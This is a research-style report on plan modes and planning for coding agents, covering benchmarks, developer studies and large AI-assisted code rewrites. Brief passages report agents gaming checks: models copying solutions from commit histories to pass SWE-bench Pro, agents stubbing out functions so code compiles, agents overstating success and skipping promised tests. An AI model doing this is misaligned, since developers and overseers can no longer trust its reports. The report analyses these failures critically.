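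All four models are weaker than those in current coding agents. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports a small test of a similar workflow with a newer model, GPT-5.4. The test added an instruction to research, plan, implement and verify, and used 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs. At low reasoning effort, the instruction left accuracy unchanged and raised the cost by 56%. At medium effort, the agent solved eight tasks it had failed without the instruction, but failed four it had solved. At high effort, it gained five tasks and lost two. These net gains are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

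### Consulting a planner before the first edit

A fixed workflow contains no information about the specific bug. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested plans that a second model wrote for each bug after the agent had investigated it.

They began with 500 trajectories of Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. In 476 of them, the agent tried to edit the project's source code, and the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run. Before that, the agent read files, ran commands and tried to reproduce the bug.

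PAUSE intercepts that first edit before the harness executes it. A separate planner, which has no tools, receives the bug report and the record of the agent's work so far, but not the intercepted edit. It writes one plan that identifies the likely cause, the code to change and the fix. The harness adds the plan to the conversation, and the agent continues, keeping everything it has already learned. The agent may follow the plan or try something else.

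The agent solved many more tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner. Patel and colleagues compared PAUSE with two other ways of advising an agent while it works, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the adviser in all three. LivePlan calls the adviser when simple rules detect trouble, such as repeated actions. In SICA, an overseer model reviews the work at intervals.

| Method, in SWE-agent | Solved, SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | Solved, SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks) | Cost of the advice, Verified | Cost of the advice, Multilingual |
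|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50.2% | 28.3% | None | None |
| LivePlan | 61.8% | 39.3% | $26.10 | $16.41 |
| SICA | 67.6% | 44.3% | $231.71 | $159.63 |
| PAUSE | 65.0% | 43.0% | $26.13 | $23.68 |

The gains in the paper's summary are percentage points, though they are written with a percent sign. On Verified, the share of tasks solved rose from 50.2% to 65.0%, which is 14.8 points, or 29% more solved tasks. On Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, the agent solved 129 tasks, 52% more than the 85 it had solved before. The advice cost about five cents per task on Verified.

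PAUSE's leads over LivePlan are not statistically significant on either benchmark (p = 0.11 and p = 0.18), so Patel and colleagues' tests don't establish their claim that PAUSE is more effective than rule-based monitoring. SICA's leads over PAUSE are not statistically significant either. The cost difference is much clearer, since SICA's advice cost seven to nine times as much as PAUSE's, and the agent itself used about twice as many tokens with SICA.

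The gain also depends on the harness. It was 16.8 points in OpenHands but only 6.0 in Pi, which Ronacher uses. Part of the difference is probably because the agent in Pi sometimes changed source code through shell commands, which PAUSE does not intercept.

### Does the timing matter?

It makes sense to plan shortly before the first edit, because the planner then has some evidence and the agent hasn't yet committed to a repair. To test this, Patel and colleagues restored recorded failures to different points and asked for a new plan at each one. On the 161 failures they could compare at every point, planning at the usual point, the agent's last recorded reasoning step before its first edit, led to 56 successes. Planning immediately before the edit led to 50, as did planning after 90% of the agent's actions. Planning after 20% led to only 43.

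None of these differences is statistically significant. The test gives some support to the view that planning too early is worse, but almost none to the view that the first edit is the best time to plan. In a smaller comparison of 29 runs, waiting until a later edit to plan produced the same number of successes as planning at the first edit, 15.

*Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) examines planning in a very different kind of programming, where agents wrote programs for graphics processors over several rounds. An explicit plan made the results worse when the planner had no feedback from earlier attempts. With accurate feedback, planning helped, mainly for weaker models, and made little difference for strong ones.

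An agent in a strict, read-only plan mode may be unable to write a test that reproduces the bug, so its plan can rest on less evidence than the plans in PAUSE. Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off directly. When the cause of a bug is unknown, though, it would be reasonable to let the agent reproduce the bug before asking it for a plan.

### Is it the plan or the stronger model?

GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the small model it advised. Its plans gave the cause of the bug and the repair, and finding these is often the hardest part of the job. The planner may also have recalled the fixes from training, since the benchmark's issues and fixes are public and Patel and colleagues could not rule out that it had seen them.

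A test on recorded failures can separate the effect of planning from that of this outside help, which the live runs can't do. The researchers resumed 223 failed runs of Qwen3-Coder and 174 of Devstral-small from just before the first edit and varied the source of the plan.

| What the agent received | Qwen3-Coder: failures recovered, of 223 | Devstral-small: failures recovered, of 174 |
|---|---|---|
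| Nothing | 9 | 14 |
| A prompt to reconsider its reasoning | 13 | 17 |
| A plan from its own model | 12 | 20 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 | 12 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 29 |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 53 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a plan from its own model recovered only three more failures than continuing without one, while a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 70 more. Almost all the benefit therefore came from the stronger model. However, the agent had already failed these tasks, so its own model was perhaps unlikely to do much better the second time.

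A poor plan can also do harm. Patel and colleagues tried another small model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, as the planner on recorded runs of the whole benchmark. The share of solved tasks fell from 45.6% to 43.4%, because its plans made more successful runs fail than they made failed runs succeed. Of 178 runs that had originally succeeded, 10 failed when resumed without an added plan, 10 failed with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 failed with plans from the small model.

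Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, report a more favorable result for self-written plans. They ran the same Qwen3-Coder model inside Claude Code on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 42.8% without a plan, 48.2% after writing its own plan of up to eight steps, and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent's own planning therefore raised the solve rate by 5.4 percentage points, and using the stronger model's plan instead added another 9.6.

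Even the 5.4-point gain may not come entirely from having a plan. The planning phase gave the agent up to 500 turns to explore the code, on top of the 100 repair turns it had in every condition. An agent with the same extra turns to explore but no plan might have closed some of the gap. The gain was also smaller in other harnesses, at 1.4 points in OpenCode and 1.8 in mini-swe-agent.

Plans from Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model used as a planner, led to scores of 54.2% or 56.0%, depending on the settings, slightly below the result with Sonnet 4.5. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus may have written plans that assumed too much of the small model carrying them out. If so, asking the planner for explicit steps should help when an expensive model plans and a cheap one edits.

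### Why stronger models gain less

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested planning with a to-do list on models of different sizes. In one condition, the agent wrote a task list at the start and the harness showed it the current list on every turn. In the other, the researchers removed the list and all instructions about it. Nemotron-3 is a family of Nvidia models whose sizes are given in billions of parameters.

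| Model | Solved without the list | Solved with the list | Cost per task without the list | Cost per task with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the smallest model's gain on these SWE-bench Verified tasks is statistically significant. Without the list, it often gave up, and 69% of its runs ended before it had edited anything, compared with 28% with the list. The two strongest models instead tended to keep checking a patch long after finishing it. The list seems to have helped them stop, which cut their costs by about 30%. The largest Nemotron model's median run fell from 108 turns to 74.

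Strong models may have already learned in training most of what a planning step would add. Thangarajah and colleagues tested a similar idea by training Qwen3-Coder on 576 examples of a larger model's planning, but not the repairs that followed. Without a planning step, the trained model solved 53.8% of the tasks, 11 points more than before. It solved 53.2% when asked to write a plan first, so the step no longer helped. A second version, trained on both the planning and the repairs, still gained 3 points from writing a plan.

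### Switching plan mode on and off

The cloud-computing company Runpod published the most direct test of a commercial plan-first workflow, *is plan mode worth it?* It compares three modes in Claude Code on 22 tasks, many of them new features for well-known open-source projects, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with five runs per mode. In the first mode, the agent started work immediately. In the second, it planned with read-only tools and then continued in the same session. In the third, it saved the plan to a file and carried it out in a new session.

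Planning barely changed the average score, which was 86.9 without planning, 86.9 with planning in the same session and 86.8 with planning and a new session. It raised the average cost per task from $1.19 to about $2.65, and the average time from about 6 minutes to 10 in the same session or 12 in a new one. Fan and colleagues' task list saved money with strong models, but a separate planning phase evidently did not.

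Planning in the same session raised the score on six tasks, lowered it on eleven and left five unchanged. The three tasks with the lowest scores without planning all improved, including one to add rate limiting to the web framework FastAPI, where the score rose from 41 to 59. Planning might well help most where the agent struggles, but three tasks aren't enough to show it, because the lowest scores in any set of runs are partly bad luck and tend to rise on a second try. Half the tasks scored 95 or more without planning, which left almost no room for improvement. Runpod Labs doesn't describe its scoring method, so it's unclear what a difference of a few points means.

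A smaller test by the developer Alexander Pavlov, reported in *Planman*, had a similar result. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 35 of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified both with and without plan mode. It solved 37 with Pavlov's plugin, which makes Claude criticise and revise its plan before starting work. On all 500 tasks, Claude Code solved 374 with the plugin and 300 without it, but 60 of those 74 additional successes came from 78 tasks on which the ordinary version had produced no patch. On the other 422 tasks, the plugin was ahead by 3.3 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Criticising a plan may be more valuable than writing one, but an independent test would be more convincing than one by the plugin's author.

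Code that passes its tests can also be insecure. For Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (August 2026), a researcher had Claude Sonnet 5, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.5 each build a small web application for storing documents, once in plan mode and once in the default mode. All six versions had the same serious flaw, which let any logged-in user open other users' documents.

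Planning had no consistent effect on the other flaws. GPT-5.5's planned version was more secure than its unplanned one, which exposed password-reset codes under certain settings. Composer 2.5's planned version was the least secure of the six. If the operator forgot to set a secret key, it fell back on a publicly visible one, which an attacker could use to log in as an administrator. One run per condition is too few to show whether plan mode makes code safer or less safe on average, but these results do show that a planned application can still be insecure.

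### What a person could add to the plan

Most of these experiments use tasks where the right answer is fixed in advance. A SWE-bench issue comes with tests that check whether the repair is correct, and the agent can't ask anyone what they wanted. A plan mode has little chance to help here, since much of its purpose is to let a user settle open questions and reject a bad approach. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), which also tests plans that a model writes once and passes on, cautions that revising the plan or interacting repeatedly may change the results.

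*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what agents worked out during their runs with a validated list of what a good plan for each task should contain. Averaged over six models, Claude Code covered 80% of the points about where to make the change, 65% about how to make it, and only 42% about constraints and validation. Codex and OpenCode scored lower in all three categories, but their scores fell in the same order. If Liu and colleagues are right that omitting a phase from a plan can stop an agent from doing useful work it would otherwise do, adding a line about tests may be one of the most useful corrections a user can make.

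Datadog's request for the document application didn't specify who should be able to read a document. In plan mode, Sonnet 5 offered choices about deployment and software frameworks, and the researcher accepted the recommended option each time. Adding "only the owner and administrators may open a file" to the plan might have prevented the flaw that all six versions shared. Including that rule in the original request might have worked just as well, but reading a plan gives the user another chance to notice that the rule is missing.

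## How well do people review an agent's plan?

Reviewing a plan gives the user an extra chance to notice a missing rule, but this helps only if the user reads the plan closely and the agent then follows it. Developers often skim plans, and many people trust plans that are plausible but wrong. In the one study that traced reviewers' additions into the code, agents carried out most of the additions, but agents using ordinary plan modes often dropped requests for tests and final checks.

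### How developers read plans

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners, nine of them at large software companies, about the plans that agents write for them. Six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or moving straight on. One would read at most a page before accepting a plan. Another spent less than five minutes on a plan but reviewed the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the change later or expected to inspect the result.

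That can be a sensible use of time when the change is easy to undo and someone will read the code anyway, but one developer thought that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another blamed a habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" on the agent's constant requests for confirmation.

Even a careful reader can't check an assumption that the plan leaves out. One interviewee described a plan built on a dependency that could never have worked, because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The plan for recoverable notes could fail in the same way. If the company has promised its customers that deletion is immediate and permanent, keeping deleted notes for 30 days would break that promise, even though nothing in the plan would look wrong.

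Some interviewees also doubted that an agent would follow an accepted plan. One had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code. Another, however, barely reviewed the finished code because they had already read about it in the plan.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found similar differences among 17 experienced developers. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. Five of the 17 treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, which let them replace much of their code review with the easier task of checking the plan. Another developer read and approved every line of code, because colleagues make decisions in meetings that depend on that developer knowing exactly how the code works. Neither set of interviews is large enough to show how common each habit is.

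### What an approval means

A high approval rate can make plans look better than they are. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, an agent that Atlassian built into Jira, its task tracker, for its own engineers. HULA used GPT-4 to choose which files to change and to plan the changes. The engineer could edit the plan or ask for a new one, and HULA wrote code only after the engineer approved the plan. In the figures below, which cover two months in 2024, a pull request is a proposal to add a change to the shared code.

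| Stage | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged the code | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans, but only 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. The largest drop came after engineers could see the code HULA had written. Engineers could also copy the code to a branch and finish it by hand, which these figures may not include. In a survey of 109 users, 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the task description, and 36% agreed that the changes matched how they would have done the work themselves.

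The survey asked about users' general experience, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the approval rate. Still, the gap most likely exists because engineers had to approve a plan to see any code, and approving took almost no effort. Many probably approved plans just to see what the agent would do. Approval given only to continue is poor evidence that someone has checked the plan. This is still true with current agents, although they would surely get more code merged than GPT-4, which is now very old.

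### Trusting a plan that is wrong

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people can recognise a bad plan. They recruited 248 people online and gave them six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card, to complete with a GPT-3.5-based agent in a simulated environment. Three tasks came with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. About half the people could edit the plans, and the rest could only read them.

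The clearest result comes from a currency task with two transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. The agent failed every time in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, yet 89% of one group and 80% of the other had trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

People trusted the other two flawed plans about as much or more, but that was less of a mistake than He and colleagues' scoring implies, because the flawed plan for the credit card task still led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs.

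Being able to edit the plan didn't make people better judges of it. Some participants repaired the currency plan, which raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. Others damaged correct plans, and the three correct plans fell from a quality score of 5 out of 5 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. Checking the agent's actions one at a time helped more consistently. On a trip-planning task, it raised success from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan. Even with a top-rated plan, 235 of 717 cases ended in a wrong result.

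This experiment shows that most people can read a tidy plan that is certain to fail and not notice. Felder and colleagues cite it as evidence that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust, but it doesn't quite show an increase because it had no comparison group without a plan. Developers would presumably do better with familiar code than members of the public did with an unfamiliar simulated assistant, but perhaps not much better in a project they don't know.

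### A plan designed to be questioned

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for VS Code, to make the weak points of a plan easier to find. The agent must list its assumptions and mark whether each one is based on a file in the project, an outside source, a check it will run later, or nothing. It also gives its reasons for important decisions and the alternatives it rejected. Each phase ends with acceptance criteria, such as a test that must pass. Waypoint collapses details that only the agent needs.

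The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion. Anything the developer doesn't reject counts as accepted. In the notes example, the developer would be much less likely to miss the assumption that no other program reads the notes table if the plan stated it and marked it as unsupported than if the plan left it out.

Sixteen developers, students and researchers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with an ordinary plan mode. Half used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both features were for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of the participants knew. The features were recoverable deletion, which is much like this report's running example, and manual ordering of the bookmarks in a list.

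Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with the native plan modes, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Participants asked for 21 rounds of revision in each condition, but they put more into each round with Waypoint. Felder and colleagues split every comment and prompt into separate requests and sorted them by purpose.

| What the reviewer did | Waypoint | Native plan mode |
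|---|---|---|
| Asked for tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Corrected or added software behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Constrained how to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Asked for clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Asked for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Asked for changes to the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Directed the agent's process or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Endorsed part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

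With Waypoint, participants spent less effort on making the plan readable and more on what the software should do and how to check it, which is mostly an improvement. But the better format didn't make everyone review the plan, and seven of the 32 sessions contained no requests or comments.

Participants also reported more control over the planned work with Waypoint, at 4.13 out of 5 compared with 3.25. They were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 compared with 3.38), but that difference (p = 0.035) would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings tested. Felder and colleagues were evaluating their own tool, and participants could probably guess this because they watched a tutorial on it.

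Scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly, and neither did participants' ratings of how well they understood what the plan would change and why. But when asked directly which tool had given them a better understanding, 15 of the 16 chose Waypoint. With three questions and 16 people, the quiz could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, it is a little worrying that people felt readier to hand over the work without measurably understanding it better.

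Felder and colleagues reply that users don't need to understand the whole codebase, as long as they can judge the plan's scope, assumptions and evidence. That is reasonable, and it applies to the two quiz questions about the codebase, but the third asked how the participant's own plan handled a particular requirement.

### Do agents keep what reviewers add?

Felder and colleagues then had agents implement all 32 accepted plans without human help. The researchers checked the code for 51 of the reviewers' additions, counting only those that concerned the software's behaviour, how to build it or how to check it. Agents kept 31 of the 33 additions from the Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 from the native ones.

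One reviewer using Waypoint asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with a display of the days remaining, and the finished trash page included it. A reviewer using native plan mode asked the agent to check its finished work against every requirement in the original ticket. The accepted plan included this check, but the agent never did it. Another reviewer wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one, so the plan introduced a shared module for reading bookmarks. The agent wrote the module but used it in only one place, and added the filter separately everywhere else, across 34 files.

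Six of the seven commitments lost in native plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages, and the seventh was the shared module. So all seven corrections to the software's behaviour reached the code. The two failures with Waypoint were a missing restore button, although the server could restore bookmarks, and the use of a list-sorting technique that the plan had explicitly ruled out.

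These are small numbers, but they suggest that a developer who adds "keep deleted notes for 30 days" to a plan will probably get it. The agent may skip a step such as "check every requirement at the end", so the developer should confirm that it was done. Liu and colleagues also found that agents often skip steps of a fixed workflow.

Waypoint's better record may owe more to what happens after approval than to the review. Unlike the native agents, its agents were instructed to check every acceptance criterion and attach evidence, which gave them a strong reason to run the tests they had promised. The study compares two complete ways of working that differ in the plan's format, the review screen and the instructions for implementation, so it can't show which of these made the difference. The reviewers' additions also differed between conditions, so the two groups of agents had different commitments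 to fulfill.

### What the passing tests missed

To check the finished features, Felder and colleagues wrote 15 tests for recoverable deletion and 13 for list ordering. All 32 implementations passed every test for their feature, as did 16 more that agents produced without a plan. On these tests alone, neither planning nor reviewing the plan made any difference.

But the tests covered only the database and the server, not the screens, the program that updates the search index or other background jobs. One agent working from a native plan stopped when it had finished the server and made none of the planned web and mobile changes. Its code passed every test, even though it failed type checking, an automatic check that the parts of a program fit together. In the notes application, this would be like adding the `deleted_at` column without building the trash page. Deleted notes would be safe in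 the database, but users couldn't get them back.

The two conditions did differ on other measures. Agents working from Waypoint plans wrote an average of 7.6 new test cases, compared with 3.3 in the native condition. They broke none of the project's existing tests, while two native implementations each broke one. Type checking passed for 15 of the 16 Waypoint implementations and 13 of the 16 native ones. Waypoint also took longer (21.7 minutes compared with 15.0) and cost more ($4.15 per run compared with $3.29). More tests don't necessarily mean better code, and nobody in the study judged the finished features as a user would.

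Many developers nonetheless rely on test results. Several whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took passing tests as proof that the agent's code was correct. One would stop looking at the source code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. That guarantee would be hard to give because, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out, tests can reveal defects but can't show that there are none. A plan lists what should exist, so comparing it with the changed files would have exposed the missing web and mobile work within minutes.

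### Should people read the plan or the code?

The argument for concentrating on the plan is that mistakes are easier to fix before they become code. In *No Vibes Allowed*, Horthy (2025) argues that a flawed plan can produce many flawed lines of code. Horthy, who runs HumanLayer, a company that works on coding agents, adds that plans help a team keep a shared understanding of how its software is changing. Tane, another practitioner, has the agent write up its research before it plans. Tane calls this document "my review surface" because it shows whether the agent has understood the system.

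Horthy has also tried the extreme version of this approach, which is to write good specifications and stop reading the code. In Qodo's podcast episode *Closing the gap* (2026), he recalls telling people to do this in August 2025. Some months later his team concluded that its own code was terrible and rebuilt almost the whole product. His cofounder wrote code by hand for about two weeks to get the foundations right.

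Long plans were part of the problem. The team had been reviewing thousand-line plans, and the finished code still differed from them by about 20%, so someone had to read the code as well. For a 2,000-line change, Horthy now prefers a design document of about 200 lines. It sets out the main decisions and leaves the rest to code review. According to the episode's summary, such documents cut rework from 50% to under 5%, but Horthy gives no measurements, and in the conversation the 5% sounds more like a goal. Neither side is neutral, since Qodo sells code review tools and Horthy's company promotes planning.

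Reading the code has weaknesses too. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents' code is harder to understand than their own, that there is a lot of it, and that they have to review everything again after each fix in case the agent changed something else. Attention can also fade. Felder and colleagues cite a long-term study in which reviewers approved more and commented less as they saw more agent-written pull requests.

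A wrong intention, such as including deleted notes in exports, is easier to catch in a plan, where the reader can find it in one sentence instead of working it out from several files. A missing trash page can be found only by checking the finished work. For a change that is easy to reverse, the best use of limited time is probably to read a short plan that states the main decisions, then review the code properly. If a developer will do only one of these, reading the code is the better choice, because agents depart from plans too often for reading the plan to replace reviewing the code.

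When an agent will do something that can't be undone, such as running a migration that deletes a column from the live database, reading the code afterwards is too late. The developer has to catch any mistake in the plan or the command before the command runs.

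## Which programming tasks do coding agents complete, and which do they fail?

In late 2026, coding agents can finish some jobs that would take a team of programmers a year, as long as an existing program or a thorough set of tests defines the right result. They do much worse when a job requires judging what is worth doing. They also sometimes overstate their success, so their own reports aren't enough to tell whether a job is finished.

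SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and METR's time horizon are widely used to test agents in general. They score a model and its harness on the finished work, and none compares plan mode with ordinary use.

### SWE-bench Pro: adding features to existing projects

SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. The agent receives a description of a feature and the code as it stood before developers added it. It has to write the feature so that hidden tests pass, without breaking anything that already worked. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

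OpenAI also audited the tasks and estimated that about 30% are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents judged 200 of these to be broken, with a researcher making the final decision. Experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken.

Some tests require details that the request never mentions. In the notes application, such a test would fail an agent for naming the new column `removed_at` instead of `deleted_at`. Some requests omit a requirement that the tests enforce, and others are misleading. These defects make agents look worse than they are. Other tests check too little, so an unfinished feature can pass, which makes agents look better than they are.

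The top score of 80.3%, or 587 solved tasks, can't be taken at face value because it includes broken tasks. The investigator agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or at least 105 by the second. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes fixes for exploits in the benchmark and warns that stronger models may find new ones.

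Models also did worse on code that wasn't public. In early results from Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones. The gap may be smaller for newer models, but according to Morph, a company that sells coding tools, the leaderboard had no standardized public-set scores for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra in mid-September 2026.

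OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Agents can evidently add most well-defined features to an existing project, but the benchmark's scores are now a poor way to choose between the leading agents. Passing tests is also a lower standard than developers apply to each other's work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in March that projects would reject many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

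### Terminal-Bench: jobs on the command line

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks in a real terminal. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, the agents write and debug code, configure systems and recover from failures, all without a graphical interface.

Agents are close to solving the older version, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored 87.4% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for it in September 2026. Version 3.0 replaced the tasks with 74 harder ones in seven domains. Terminal-Bench published the first results for version 3.0 before GPT-6 Astra was available. In those results, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 33.8%.

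This benchmark's maintainers also had to fix 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, nearly a third, about the same share that OpenAI found broken in SWE-bench Pro. Some tasks depended on outside software that had since changed, some gave the agent too little time or memory, and some had instructions that didn't match their tests.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, the current version, dates from August 2026. For this version, the maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that all the latest models solved every time and two whose solutions had become public. Agents now have eight hours for each task, and the leading ones rarely run out of time. The maintainers still see "lots of room to improve" in the results. Because so many tasks change between versions, a score on one version is weak evidence of how an agent would do on another.

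### METR's time horizon: how long a task is for a person

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it would be expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures, which has the form:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
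```

Here `t` is the time a person needs for the task, `h` is the 50% time horizon, and `b` is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When `t` equals `h`, the agent has a 50% chance of success. A user who wants 80% reliability has to choose shorter tasks. If `b` is 1, for example, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of three hours or less.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not agents, which are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times come from skilled contractors who had never seen the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third and always failed another third, so running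 a failed task again may not help.

Estimates of long time horizons are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that few of the tasks are long enough to challenge such a model. METR (2026) also measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In a separate post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the analysis cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

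*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new evaluations that METR published in November 2026, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the results as continued exponential improvement in some abilities and weaker performance on tasks that depend on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

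### Two large rewrites

In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a program from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting, and lists recent rewrites at five companies, two of them particularly well documented.

| | Bun | GitHub Copilot's agent software |
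|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Supervision | One engineer | One engineer for most of the work, with support from a team |
| Delivery | One change of about a million lines | 128 pull requests, with normal releases continuing |
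| Checks | Existing tests, reviewing agents, the engineer's own reading | Automated tests and human review |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust because Bun kept crashing or leaking memory, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port.

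In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes discussing with Claude for about three hours how each pattern in the old code should look in Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions into a porting guide, which two reviewing agents and Sumner checked. After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448.

At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it, two looked for faults and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. The first complete version didn't compile, so the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. They then reduced the number of test files with failures from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests removed or skipped.

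For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one point the goal was to make the code compile, so agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs. The code compiled, but the program could no longer do what those functions were for. One change to the reviewers' instructions stopped this within a few hours.

A test suite with more than a million checks still missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code did necessary work inside a debugging check. Rust omits the equivalent check from the released version of a program, so the work was skipped. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release.

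GitHub took a more gradual approach with the software that runs Copilot's agent. Its engineers connected new Rust parts to the remaining TypeScript, so the product kept working throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, thinks a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of tokens, leaving out the people who supported and reviewed the work. If the 128 pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, so reviewing them must have taken people considerable work.

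### Why the rewrites were feasible

Both teams already had a program that behaved correctly. When an agent was unsure how Bun should handle an unusual file name, it could find the answer in the Zig code. Agents adding a feature from a short request have no such reference, so they must guess or ask.

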